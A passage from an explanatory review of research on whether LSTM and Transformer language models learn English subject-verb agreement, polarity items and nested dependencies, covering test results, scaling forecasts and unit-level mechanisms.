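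The researchers trained three models on the Wikipedia text of Gulordava and colleagues. The first was a 5-gram model, and the second was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained with the 2018 study's settings. The third was a similar LSTM that also learned to predict each word's supertag, a detailed label for the kinds of phrase the word combines with. This training gave it direct information about syntax, which the plain LSTM had to infer from the text. The test compared the probabilities of whole sentences.

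For comparison, 100 people on a crowdworking site each saw 76 pairs of sentences and chose the more acceptable sentence in each pair. The researchers excluded 16 people who made more than one error on ten pairs with simple agreement, which left about 84 judgements for each version of a construction. This filter must have raised the human score for simple agreement a little, since it removed the people who did worst on it.

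| Agreement | LSTM | LSTM with supertags | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 57% | 69% | 85% |
| Across an object relative clause | 50% | 57% | 85% |
| Inside an object relative clause | 84% | 89% | 78% |

The 5-gram model scored about 50% whenever the subject was far from the verb, so the answers could not be predicted from short word sequences. It scored only 79% on simple agreement because many of the subject-verb combinations never occurred in its training text, and in those cases it defaulted to the more frequent verb form.

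The plain LSTM was almost perfect on sentential complements (99%), so it did not simply agree with the first noun. Even in simple agreement, its accuracy depended on the verb, at 100% with "is" and "are" but only 60% with "swims". Supertags raised accuracy in long coordinations from 61% to 81% but made no difference across object relatives without "that", where both networks scored 52%.

### The rule behind the errors

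A breakdown by the number of each noun shows that the plain LSTM was far from random, even though its average of 50% is what guessing would produce. "Other noun" means the noun inside the relative clause.

| | Both singular | Subject singular, other noun plural | Subject plural, other noun singular | Both plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb across a subject relative | 89% | 5% | 30% | 100% |
| Reflexive across an object relative | 82% | 10% | 33% | 93% |
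| Verb across an object relative (with "that", people as subjects) | 83% | 51% | 18% | 50% |

A network that always made the verb agree with the nearest noun would score 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%. The first two rows come close to this but also show a bias toward the plural. The results across a prepositional phrase were similar. In sentences like "The author next to the security guards smiles", the LSTM chose the right verb only 8% of the time.

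The preference was different in object relatives, where the number of the main subject should have determined the verb but had practically no effect. When the embedded subject was singular, the network chose a singular main verb 83% of the time if the main subject was singular and 82% if it was plural. When the embedded subject was plural, the figures were 51% and 50%. The network's choice depended instead on the number of the embedded subject, with a general preference for singular verbs that Marvin and Linzen compare to that of young children.

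The embedded verb has the same number as the embedded subject, so these scores cannot show whether the network followed the verb or the subject. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) estimated how much each word contributed to the predictions of the LSTM released by Gulordava and colleagues. In object relatives, the embedded verb contributed most on average, and the true subject was the most influential word in only 16% of sentences with "that".

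### Why the LSTM beat people inside object relatives

In "The farmer that the parents love swims", the embedded verb "love" comes directly after its subject, "parents". Choosing the verb form that agrees with the nearest noun therefore gives the right answer, and the only distracting noun, "farmer", is at the start of the sentence. But people seem to confuse the two nouns because both are subjects, regardless of the distance between them. Marvin and Linzen conclude that interference depends on proximity in the networks and on syntactic role in people.

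Reading times support the claim about people. In a 2009 experiment by Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 60 people read sentences such as "The marines who the officer want to promote". The incorrect verb form "want" slowed readers less when the first noun was "marines" than when it was "marine", although the verb's subject is "officer". Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven Transformers on the same sentences in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*. None reproduced the full human pattern, so the difference between people and networks in this construction is not limited to LSTMs.

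Confusing the two subjects of a sentence cannot explain all the human errors, though. Marvin and Linzen's participants were right 94% of the time when both nouns were singular but only 76% when both were plural, and confusing the nouns would not change the verb in either case. Each figure is based on only about 84 judgements, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but some people probably found these sentences hard. The LSTM's six-point lead is therefore weak evidence about its grammar.

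The lead also depended on the word "that". Without it, the LSTM scored 71% and people 79%. The network was right at least 91% of the time when the embedded subject was plural, but no more than 51% when it was singular, as in "The author the security guard likes laughs". Marvin and Linzen suggest that the network may have learned to predict a plural verb after several nouns, as in "the author and the guard". Hao's results point to a simpler cause, the verb "like". Because "like" is also a common preposition, it is likely in many contexts where "likes" is not. In the released LSTM, wrongly choosing "like" accounted for 63% of the errors in this construction, and leaving out the pairs testing this verb raised accuracy from 85% to 93%.

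### A flawed test of polarity items

The pairs with negative polarity items tested word frequency as well as grammar. On simple pairs such as "No students have ever lived here" and the ungrammatical "Most students have ever lived here", a model with no useful information would score about 50%, but the 5-gram model scored 6%. When it lacked counts for longer sequences, it fell back on shorter ones, and "most students" is presumably more frequent than "no students".

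The same model scored 60% on pairs with a relative clause ("No authors that the security guards…" against "The authors that no security guards…"). Sequences such as "that the" are more common than "that no", and this outweighed the rarity of the beginning "No authors".

The LSTM's scores of 40% and 41% are therefore hard to interpret. Suppose it assigns "Most students" eight times the probability of "No students", but assigns "ever" four times the probability after "No students have" that it does after "Most students have". If the other words make no difference, the ungrammatical sentence is still twice as probable. Marvin and Linzen saw something like this when they plotted the probability of each word. The LSTM assigned "ever" a higher probability in the grammatical sentence, but the difference was too small to offset the ungrammatical sentence's advantage on the other words.

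Hu and colleagues later avoided the problem by comparing only the probability of the polarity item itself, across four versions of each sentence:

A. No managers that respected the guard have had any luck.
B. The managers that respected no guard have had any luck.
C. The managers that respected the guard have had any luck.
D. No managers that respected no guard have had any luck.

Only A and D are grammatical. A model passes if "any" is more probable in A than in C, in D than in B, and in A than in B. Favoring "any" whenever the sentence contains "no" isn't enough to pass, because B also contains "no". The paper gives the chance of passing with random probabilities as 5/32, but 5 of the 24 possible orderings satisfy the conditions, so the chance is about 21%.

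### The same network, retrained

Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation*, as a baseline for a method that trains LSTMs to imitate a tree-building model. They trained a baseline LSTM, also with two layers of 650 units, on the same Wikipedia text. They tried many combinations of training settings and chose the one with the lowest perplexity on validation text, without using the syntax test. The chosen settings included smaller batches of sentences and a much lower learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

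| | LSTM of 2018 | LSTM of 2019 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 78.65 | 53.73 | |
| Agreement, average of ten constructions | 71% | 87% | 86% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 57% | 89% | 85% |
| Across an object relative | 50% | 77% | 85% |
| Across an object relative without "that" | 52% | 70% | 82% |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | 55% | 64% | 87% |

The retrained LSTM matched or beat people on seven constructions, all involving agreement. Without using grammatical labels, it also outperformed the less well-trained 2018 network with supertags, which had averaged 79% on agreement. But it remained well behind people on main verbs after object relatives, and its accuracy on reflexives across a relative clause had improved by only nine points.

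Other researchers also got better results from LSTMs. Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, trained a three-layer LSTM on the same text as the 2018 model, with about as many parameters. It reached a perplexity of 49.5 and scored 84.5% on agreement across object relatives, and 75.7% when the relative clauses omitted "that". They concluded that the 2018 study had underestimated what LSTMs learn about syntax.

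It is less clear which change made the difference. Kuncoro and colleagues attribute it to optimization and differences in code. Noji and Takamura point out that the 2018 network was trained on running text, whereas theirs and the 2019 network processed each sentence separately, as the test does.

Part of the problem was that Marvin and Linzen wrote their test sentences entirely in lower case, although their network treated "The" and "the" as different words. Hao tested the network released by Gulordava and colleagues, which had the same size and training settings, and capitalized the first letter of each sentence. Accuracy rose from 65% to 84% across a prepositional phrase, and from 59% to 69% across an object relative with "that". Hao suggests that "The", which is almost always the first word of a sentence, helps the network recognize the first noun as a likely subject. This fits the small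 drop from 100% to 96% on sentential complements, where the first noun is not the subject of the tested verb. If Kuncoro and colleagues also used capitals, some of their improvement came from the test sentences instead of better training.

### Different scores at the same perplexity

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. Kuncoro and colleagues trained ten LSTMs that differed only in their seeds. Perplexity hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.16, but accuracy across object relatives had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Two such networks would typically differ by about 12 points on this construction, even though they predict ordinary text almost equally well. For polarity items across a relative clause, the standard deviation of accuracy was 12 points. Average accuracy over all agreement constructions varied much less, with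 a standard deviation of 2 points.

The 50% that Marvin and Linzen found across object relatives is about two and a half standard deviations below the average of 77% for the retrained networks. An unlucky seed is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could explain some of it.

Later studies find smaller but not always negligible differences between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and configuration, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the combinations it was at least 0.16. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), total scores on BLiMP differed by 1.6 points across three seeds of the same baseline. The estimated effect of the training method under study ranged from −0.3 to +0.9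 points, so the method could have appeared either harmful or helpful in a single run.

### Separating the network from the architecture

The retrained LSTM shows that the architecture can handle agreement across a prepositional phrase. The errors that remained after retraining, on object relatives and reflexives, are more likely to reflect a limit of LSTMs, but one network's failure cannot prove such a limit. These errors too might result from a lack of suitable examples or from a training objective that gives little weight to verb forms.

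Noji and Takamura tried to remove both of these causes. They marked the present-tense verbs and reflexive pronouns in the training text and paired each with a wrong form, such as "are" for "is". For each pair they added a penalty to the usual training loss:

max(0, δ − [log p(correct form) − log p(wrong form)])

With δ = 10, the penalty disappears only when the correct form is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one. The penalty is a far more direct training signal than ordinary text provides, since a network never learns from ordinary text that a particular form would have been an error. Accuracy rose to 99.8% across subject relatives, but only to 93.7% across object relatives and 89.4% across object relatives without "that".

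The network may still have done worse on object relatives because they were rare in training. The training text contained about 107,000 of them, compared with 373,000 subject relatives, so the researchers added up to 680,000 more sentences with object relatives. They then restricted the test to sentences about people, in which the two constructions use the same words and differ only in order and inflection ("The authors that the chef likes laugh" and "The authors that like the chef laugh"). The best average for object relatives was 97.1%, still below the result for subject relatives.

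Noji and Takamura take this as a sign of an architectural limit. The evidence is suggestive, but they tested only one size of LSTM, and 97.1% is well above the 85% that people scored on object relatives in 2018. The result shows that object relatives are harder for this LSTM even with plenty of examples, but it does not show that LSTMs cannot learn them. Reflexives were harder to improve. The penalty raised their accuracy in sentential complements from 80.8% to 97.9% but left it at about 74% across an object relative, even though the network was directly corrected on reflexive pronouns throughout training.

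## Whether more text, larger networks and newer designs remove the errors

Well-trained LSTMs still made errors across object relative clauses and on reflexive pronouns. Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) measured how much larger networks and more text help in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*. They estimated that LSTMs would need over 10 billion words to match people wherever they still fell short, and in most cases trillions to become almost perfect. LSTMs have since matched people on agreement across object relatives without any extra text. Nobody seems to have trained an LSTM on trillions of words, so the estimate for near-perfect accuracy remains untested.

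### 125 networks

Van Schijndel and colleagues trained LSTMs with two layers of 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 units on 2, 10, 20, 40 or 80 million words of Wikipedia text. For each combination of layer size and corpus size, they trained five networks, each on a different sample. The source corpus contained 103 million words, so any two of the 80-million-word samples share at least 57 million. The networks trained on the most text therefore probably vary less than they would if their samples were independent.

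The test used Marvin and Linzen's constructions but replaced the original verbs with "is/are", "was/were" and "has/have", so that even the smallest corpus would contain both forms of each verb. This made the test easier in at least one respect, since Marvin and Linzen's LSTM had done much better with "is" and "are" than with a verb like "swims".

The researchers used Bayes factors to compare groups of networks. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed accuracies are if two groups really differ than if they don't. A factor above 10 is strong evidence of a difference, and a factor below 1 favours no difference.

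| Words of training text | Bayes factor | Units per layer | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 10 million | 5,508.8 | 100 → 200 | 768.5 |
| 10 → 20 million | 0.1 | 200 → 400 | 63.5 |
| 20 → 40 million | 12.9 | 400 → 800 | 0.2 |
| 40 → 80 million | 0.2 | 800 → 1,600 | 0.1 |

Larger layers helped up to 400 units but not beyond. Similarly, Kuncoro and colleagues' 50-unit LSTM did as well as Google's far larger model on Wikipedia sentences with one attractor.

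On average, increasing the training text from 20 to 40 million words helped, but the steps before and after that did not. The average includes constructions that the networks had already mastered. For example, when a verb stood next to its subject, accuracy was above 99% from 10 million words onwards and had little room to improve. For agreement across a prepositional phrase, the last doubling gave a Bayes factor of 2.2, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

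Object relatives remained difficult. With wider layers, accuracy on the main verb rose to about 80% when the relative clause began with "that", but levelled off around 70% when "that" was omitted. Accuracy on reflexives across a relative clause stayed between 61% and 76%, regardless of network or corpus size.

All the networks had trouble choosing "have" in short coordinated verb phrases, such as "The authors laugh and have books", even though no noun stands between the subject and the second verb. The larger networks did better on "The authors know many different languages and have books", where the subject is further from the verb. Increasing the corpus from 10 to 80 million words helped with the long version but not the short one. Van Schijndel and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalize from longer phrases to shorter ones, which methods for improving long-distance memory are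 unlikely to fix. The choice of verbs may also have contributed, since Marvin and Linzen's LSTM had scored 90% on short coordination with the original verbs, compared with 82% for people.

### The extrapolation

To estimate how much text would be enough, the researchers assumed that every doubling of the corpus removes the same percentage of the remaining errors. Suppose the error rate is e₀ with N₀ words of text, and each doubling multiplies it by r. After k doublings it is e₀ × rᵏ, so reaching a target error rate e takes

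k = ln(e/e₀) / ln(r)  doublings, or  N₀ × 2ᵏ  words.

For example, if a network has an error rate of 20% after 80 million words and each doubling of the training text leaves 60% of the errors (r = 0.6), reaching 0.01% takes ln(0.0005)/ln(0.6) = 14.9 doublings, or about 2.4 trillion words. The result depends heavily on r. If each doubling leaves 80% of the errors instead, the network needs 34.1 doublings, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ words, about 600,000 times as many.

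Van Schijndel and colleagues took r for each construction from the step between 20 and 40 million words. They regarded this as conservative, because no other doubling had reduced errors as much overall. Some of their estimates, in words of training text, are:

| Construction | To match people | To reach 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | already matched | 7 × 10¹¹ |
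| Agreement in long coordinations | 1 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Agreement across an object relative | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Reflexives across a relative clause | 6 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Agreement in short coordinations | 9 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁹⁶ |

For most constructions, the networks would need far more than trillions of words of training text to reach 99.99% accuracy. They would need about 700 billion words each for agreement across prepositional phrases and across subject relatives, but at least 3 × 10¹⁷ for every other construction still below 99%. An estimate as large as 3 × 10⁹⁶ means that the networks were hardly improving with more text.

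The estimates also depend on which doubling of the training text is used to calculate r. For long coordinations, a model would need 4 × 10⁷⁸ words to match people if r is calculated from the step from 10 to 20 million words, 10 billion if it is calculated from 20 to 40 million, and 2 × 10¹⁶ if it is calculated from 40 to 80 million.

The study's estimates of how much text a network needs to reach human accuracy appear too high even on its own assumptions. In the row for object relatives, the error rate falls from 15%, the human level, to 0.01% as the text grows from 2 × 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁹ words. That is about 29 doublings, so each one multiplies the error rate by an r of about 0.78. At this rate, a network with a 20% error rate at 80 million words would reach the human level with fewer than 200 million. Even a network at chance at 80 million words would need only about 2 billion, a tenth of the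 published estimate.

### Early Transformers

The first comparisons of LSTMs and Transformers trained on the same text favoured LSTMs. Tran and colleagues trained both kinds of network on a tenth of the Wikipedia agreement data, roughly 3 million words, after searching for good settings for each. The two predicted text about equally well, with perplexities of 67.06 for the LSTM and 69.14 for the Transformer. But the LSTM chose the right verb form more often, and its lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of attractors. The same happened when the researchers trained the networks directly to predict whether the verb was singular or plural.

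Tran and colleagues also looked at which words the Transformer weighted most heavily. Some of its attention heads, the components that compute these weights, often gave the subject the highest weight, but they did so less often as the distance grew, even in sentences that the model got right. So direct access to the subject did not ensure that the model used it. The researchers suggested that LSTMs learn structure better because they must compress all earlier input into one vector.

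Two other studies used the same data. *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (2020) compared two LSTMs with two Transformers. A small Transformer had the best perplexity, but both LSTMs were more accurate on agreement than either Transformer, by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points. *Universal Transformers* (2018) introduced a Transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, which makes it recurrent in depth. This model scored 99.2% overall, better than a standard Transformer and about the same as the best LSTM with attention, although an overall score mostly reflects accuracy on easy verbs.

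These were small models. The 2019 forecast study also compared its LSTMs with two Transformers trained on much more text, OpenAI's GPT (a billion words) and BERT (3.3 billion). In seven of the ten agreement constructions, neither did better than the LSTMs. Yet Goldberg found that BERT did very well on most of the same constructions, although the results of Tran and colleagues had led him to expect Transformers to do badly.

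Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers presented the sentences. Goldberg gave BERT the whole sentence with only the verb hidden. The forecast study took its scores from Wolf (2019), *Some additional experiments extending the tech report "Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities"*. Wolf cut each sentence off at the verb, as in tests of ordinary language models. The table shows the smaller version of BERT under both conditions.

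| | BERT, whole sentence | BERT, words before the verb or pronoun | GPT, words before the verb or pronoun | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 100% | 83% | 96% | 96% |
| Short coordination | 89% | 94% | 99% | 82% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 85% | 78% | 76% | 85% |
| Across an object relative | 89% | 85% | 73% | 85% |
| Inside an object relative | 95% | 61% | 88% | 78% |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | 80% | 92% | 66% | 87% |

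Van Schijndel and colleagues suspected that the later words make the task easier. If the hidden word is the last in the sentence, for example, it has to be the main verb, and the model doesn't need to find where the relative clause ends. Goldberg had removed one such hint by leaving out Wikipedia sentences with "is" and "are", where the words after the verb often reveal its number.

But cutting the sentence also puts BERT at a disadvantage, because it learned from complete text. Its score fell from 100% to 83% even on simple agreement, in sentences such as "The author laughs" that have no relative clause or second noun. Some of BERT's low scores in the forecast study therefore reflect unfamiliar input and are weak evidence about its grammar.

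GPT is the fairer comparison because it learned to predict the next word. It did worse than people at agreement across prepositional phrases and relative clauses, and its accuracy on Wikipedia sentences fell from 82% with one attractor to 70% with four. Wolf noticed that GPT tended to fail on the same constructions as Marvin and Linzen's LSTM, and suggested that BERT's strength came more from its training task or its use of words on both sides than from attention. The comparison with GPT was still uneven, because GPT had to choose among the original verbs while the new LSTMs chose among more frequent ones. The results therefore gave little reason to think that Transformers were worse at syntax, but GPT was still unreliable after training on a billion words.

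### What happened to the forecast

Results from LSTMs alone show that the human-level estimate was wrong for agreement across object relatives. The estimate was 20 billion words of training text, but in 2020 Noji and Takamura's LSTM practically matched people on this construction after training on fewer than 90 million words, and it had to choose among the original verbs. The extrapolation varied only the amount of text and kept the training procedure fixed, so it could not account for better training.

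Reflexives fit the pessimistic view better. Across a relative clause, even LSTMs with better training or direct correction remained well below people.

Soon afterwards, Newman and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL, a transformer, scored higher than people on agreement across prepositional phrases and object relatives, at least with the few verbs Marvin and Linzen used. This result doesn't show how well an LSTM would do with the same training text, because GPT-2 XL also differed from the earlier LSTMs in size and architecture.

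Few scores on these constructions are available for the models of 2025 and 2026. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports the closest figures, which are averages over an agreement benchmark. Two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models, trained on trillions of tokens, scored 95.4% with 1 billion parameters and 95.6% with 3 billion. The smallest GPT-2 scored 91.9% and GPT-2 XL 94.1%. The Llama models' error rates are still far above 0.01%, and tripling the number of parameters lowered the rate by only 0.2 percentage points. But the averages combine sentences with and without attractors, and faulty test sentences may account for some of the errors.

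*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 open Transformers with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The models had high overall scores on BLiMP but differed widely on the most difficult sets for agreement and filler-gap dependencies. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of over 250 studies, also found that larger models and more text generally make predictions more grammatical, but that models still make more agreement errors in complex or infrequent sentences.

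The evidence from languages other than English is similar but less complete. In *Assessing the Agreement Competence of Large Language Models*, Táboas García and Wanner (2025) tested 25 models on more than 5,000 examples in Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Russian, and still found that some kinds of agreement were harder for the models than others.

Attractors still affect the probabilities that Transformers assign. In the reading-time comparison by von der Malsburg and Padó, most models gave a wrong verb a higher probability when a distracting noun matched it in number. A model can show this effect and still rank the right verb above the wrong one, so the effect is a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

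Lampinen's 2024 experiment on more deeply nested sentences can be read as a success or a failure for large models. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, cite it as evidence that even Chinchilla, a large model from DeepMind, often fails at difficult agreement. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) cites it for the finding that the model outperformed people on almost all the nested structures. Both can be true, because people find these sentences hard too. The 2019 forecast was therefore right to treat matching people and making no errors as separate targets.

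The usual test sets are too small to confirm 99.99% accuracy. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 0.01%, one would have to test it on about 30,000 independent pairs and find no errors. Marvin and Linzen's largest constructions have 22,400 pairs each, and these are not independent because they reuse the same few words.

Michaelov and Arnett's experiment suggests that errors do not always shrink steadily during training. They trained small Transformers with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size, and tested them throughout training on sentences like "The athletes near the bike know". With "is" and "are", the models at first almost always preferred "is", the more frequent form. Then they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects with a plural attractor or none, but fell for singular subjects with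 a plural attractor. It improved in all conditions only later.

Average accuracy hid the middle stage because the gains and losses partly cancelled out. Something similar may have happened in the LSTMs between 10 and 20 million words, where average accuracy did not improve. If so, the change in average accuracy at one step, whether zero or large, is a poor predictor of the change at the next.

### Recurrent designs after the LSTM

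An LSTM has to process its training text one word at a time, while a Transformer can process all the words of a passage at once. Training an LSTM on trillions of words is therefore very slow, which probably explains why the near-perfect forecast remains untested. Several newer recurrent designs, including Mamba, RWKV and parts of xLSTM, keep a fixed-size state but can be trained in parallel.

The mLSTM, one of the two building blocks of xLSTM, shows how such a design might handle agreement better. Where the LSTM of 1997 carries a vector c, the mLSTM carries a matrix C. For each word it computes a value v (the information to store), a key k (a label for it) and later a query q (a request for a label). The update is

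Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

where f and i are again a forget gate and an input gate. Leaving aside a scaling factor and the output gate, the network reads out

Cₜ qₜ = Σₛ (fₛ₊₁ × … × fₜ) iₛ (kₛ · qₜ) vₛ

with the sum running over all words s up to t. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the network could store "plural" with a key that marks an unfinished subject, and retrieve it with a matching query before the verb. The number of "cabinet" would interfere little if its key were very different. The old LSTM has no such lookup. However, a matrix with d rows and columns can keep at most d values completely separate, and stored values fade if the forget gates fall below 1. Whether training produces suitable keys is, as with the original LSTM, an empirical question.

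Few published experiments address this question directly. The most relevant come from BabyLM, a contest for models trained on at most 10 or 100 million words. In *BabyHGRN*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024) trained five architectures with 300 to 360 million parameters on the same 10 million words and reported their average scores on BLiMP, where random guessing scores 50%.

| Architecture | BLiMP average |
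|---|---|
| LSTM | 62.3% |
| Transformer | 62.6% |
| Mamba | 64.4% |
| xLSTM | 64.7% |
| HGRN2 (another recurrent design) | 67.1% |

The LSTM and the Transformer performed almost equally, and the newer recurrent networks did somewhat better. A year later, the same researchers entered a model built on the mLSTM. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (Haller, Golde and Akbik, 2025) compares it with a Transformer of about the same size. Both were trained on 100 million words, and the mLSTM model scored 74.5% on BLiMP, compared with 72.4% for the Transformer.

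That lead is small, since BLiMP scores can differ almost as much between training runs of the same model. More importantly, these averages cover 67 sets of sentence pairs, many of which do not test dependencies between distant words. A network could improve by 30 points on two of the sets and raise its average by only 0.9 points.

A second experiment in the 2025 paper again shows that perplexity may be a poor guide to test scores. A different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, reduced the mLSTM model's perplexity from 11.2 to 8.0. The model's average score over all the contest's tests rose only from 35.8 to 36.2, which is less than the variation between runs.

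Other comparisons of the new designs don't test grammar. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) found that Mamba and RWKV match Transformers at predicting measures of human language comprehension. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained a Transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV model on the same 2.1 billion tokens in the same order, with six seeds each. From very early in training, the three architectures' log probabilities for words in ordinary sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93.

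The correlation does not show that the architectures handle agreement alike. Across all the models in that study, word frequency, short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in these probabilities. Verbs that follow an attractor are so rare that the three networks could differ greatly on them and the correlation would barely change.

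## Nested clauses: how a network stores number and where it loses it

Agreement across object relative clauses remained difficult for LSTMs even after better training. These sentences have two subjects before either verb, so a network has to store the grammatical number of both at once. In 2019, researchers traced long-distance agreement in one LSTM to two of its 1,300 units. They later predicted, correctly, that such a network would fail when one long dependency sits inside another. GPT-2 failed on some of the same sentences, but larger Transformers did as well as people or better after a few examples.

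### Two numbers in reverse order

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the subjects come in the order "keys", "man", but their verbs come in the opposite order. "Holds" agrees with "man", and "are" agrees with "keys". The number stored last must be retrieved first, as in a stack. Linguists call this center embedding because the inner clause sits in the middle of the outer one.

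Distance alone does not require a network to store more than one number at a time. In "The keys near the old and rather ugly cabinet are", a single memory slot for the number of "keys" is enough, however many words intervene. In the nested sentence, a network with one slot has to either overwrite "plural" at "man" and risk getting "are" wrong, or keep "plural" and risk getting "holds" wrong. It can avoid this problem if the inner subject is right next to its verb, as in "The keys that the man holds are", because the nearest noun then gives the right number for "holds".

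### Two units out of 1,300

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues. They ablated its units one at a time, fixing each unit's activity at zero, and retested the network on constructed sentences. Only two of these ablations consistently reduced accuracy to around chance when a noun of the other number stood between subject and verb. The table shows the network's accuracy, with a dash where ablation reduced it by less than ten points.

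| | Intact | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
| Wikipedia sentences from the 2016 test | 93.9% | – | 75.3% |

Unit 988 stores the singular and unit 776 the plural, both using the LSTM's gates. In "The boy near the cars greets", unit 988's forget gate f falls towards 0 at "boy" and clears the old content, while its input gate i opens and lets in a value g that stands for "singular". During "near the cars", f stays close to 1 and i close to 0, so "cars" cannot replace the stored value. Just before the verb, the output gate opens, and the unit's connections to the output layer raise the probability of singular verbs relative to plural ones.

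The forget gate has to stay very close to 1 for this to work. With f = 0.99 and a closed input gate, 90% of the stored value is left after ten words, but with f = 0.8 only 11% is. In the actual network, the input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject. The researchers speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

The gates also need a signal that the subject's verb has not yet appeared. To look for one, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict from the network's activity how many phrases are still open at each word. They used test words for which this count didn't simply increase with position, and the regression explained 85% of the variance. Unit 1150, one of the units the regression weighted most heavily, stays active from the subject to the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between,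 and its activity drops right afterwards. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0.

A rule such as "agree with the nearest noun" would not need such a signal, so this circuit is good evidence that the LSTM's agreement depends partly on sentence structure. The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than the evidence for the number units. Removing all the syntax-related units together hurt agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size, but the researchers do not report the effect of removing unit 1150 alone.

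After these ablations, the network could still make a verb agree with an adjacent subject because at least ten other units also encode number. These units work only over short spans, since each switches to the number of the latest noun. The two long-range units almost always held the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units, which by then held the attractor's number, outweighed them.

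### Finding the error and repairing it

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues studied the same LSTM with diagnostic classifiers, simple models that learn to predict a property, here the number of the main verb, from a network's internal state. If a classifier succeeds on new sentences, the state contains that information in an easily readable form. The classifiers predicted the right number from the second layer's memory cells 91% of the time when the LSTM chose the right verb, but only 65% of the time when it chose the wrong one.

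To find where the information was lost, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each word position. They used sentences in which the attractor and the verb came three and six words after the subject. In the sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. Many errors therefore seem to begin with a weak encoding of the subject's number, which the attractor's number then replaces.

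To test this, the researchers paused the LSTM at the subject, used the classifier to predict the verb's number, and slightly changed the hidden state and memory cells in the direction that reduced the classifier's error. Then they let the network continue. On the English sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for the originals and from 70.7% to 75.6% for the nonsense versions.

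The first gain is three of 41 sentences and the second is 18 of 369. The method also requires the right answer in advance, so it is not a practical remedy. But it shows that the LSTM uses the information the classifiers detect, because changing that information at the subject changed the choice of verb several words later.

This explanation of the errors differs from that of Lakretz and colleagues, who found the long-range units intact in most failures. The two could both be right, because the classifiers use the whole state, including the more numerous short-range units, and the subjects in Wikipedia sentences are much more varied and ambiguous than the 20 nouns in the constructed sentences.

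### A prediction about a second long dependency

If only one or two units can protect a subject's number from later nouns, a network should be unable to store a second number at the same time. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this in Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, partly because the Italian LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues handled nesting better than the English one. To check that the sparse mechanism was not peculiar to one network, they first trained 19 more LSTMs with different random seeds. Of the 20 networks, 19 had a leading unit with the same gate pattern. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing two units was enough on average to reduce accuracy to chance.

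They then compared four kinds of sentence, translated here from Italian.

| | Short inner dependency | Long inner dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | The son says that the boy loves | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
| Nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

In the successive sentences, the number unit can release the first number at "says" and then store the next. In the long nested sentence, it has to hold the number of "son" until "avoids", with its input gate closed. Only the short-range units can track the number of "girl", and they switch to the plural at "fathers". No unit reliably holds the number of "girl" when the network reaches "loves".

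The LSTM behaved as predicted. It made almost no errors on successive sentences and predicted the main verb of nested ones better than chance. When the two subjects differed in number, it did worse than chance on the inner verb of long nested sentences, usually giving that verb the number of the main subject. When the inner dependency was short, it made fewer errors and stayed above chance.

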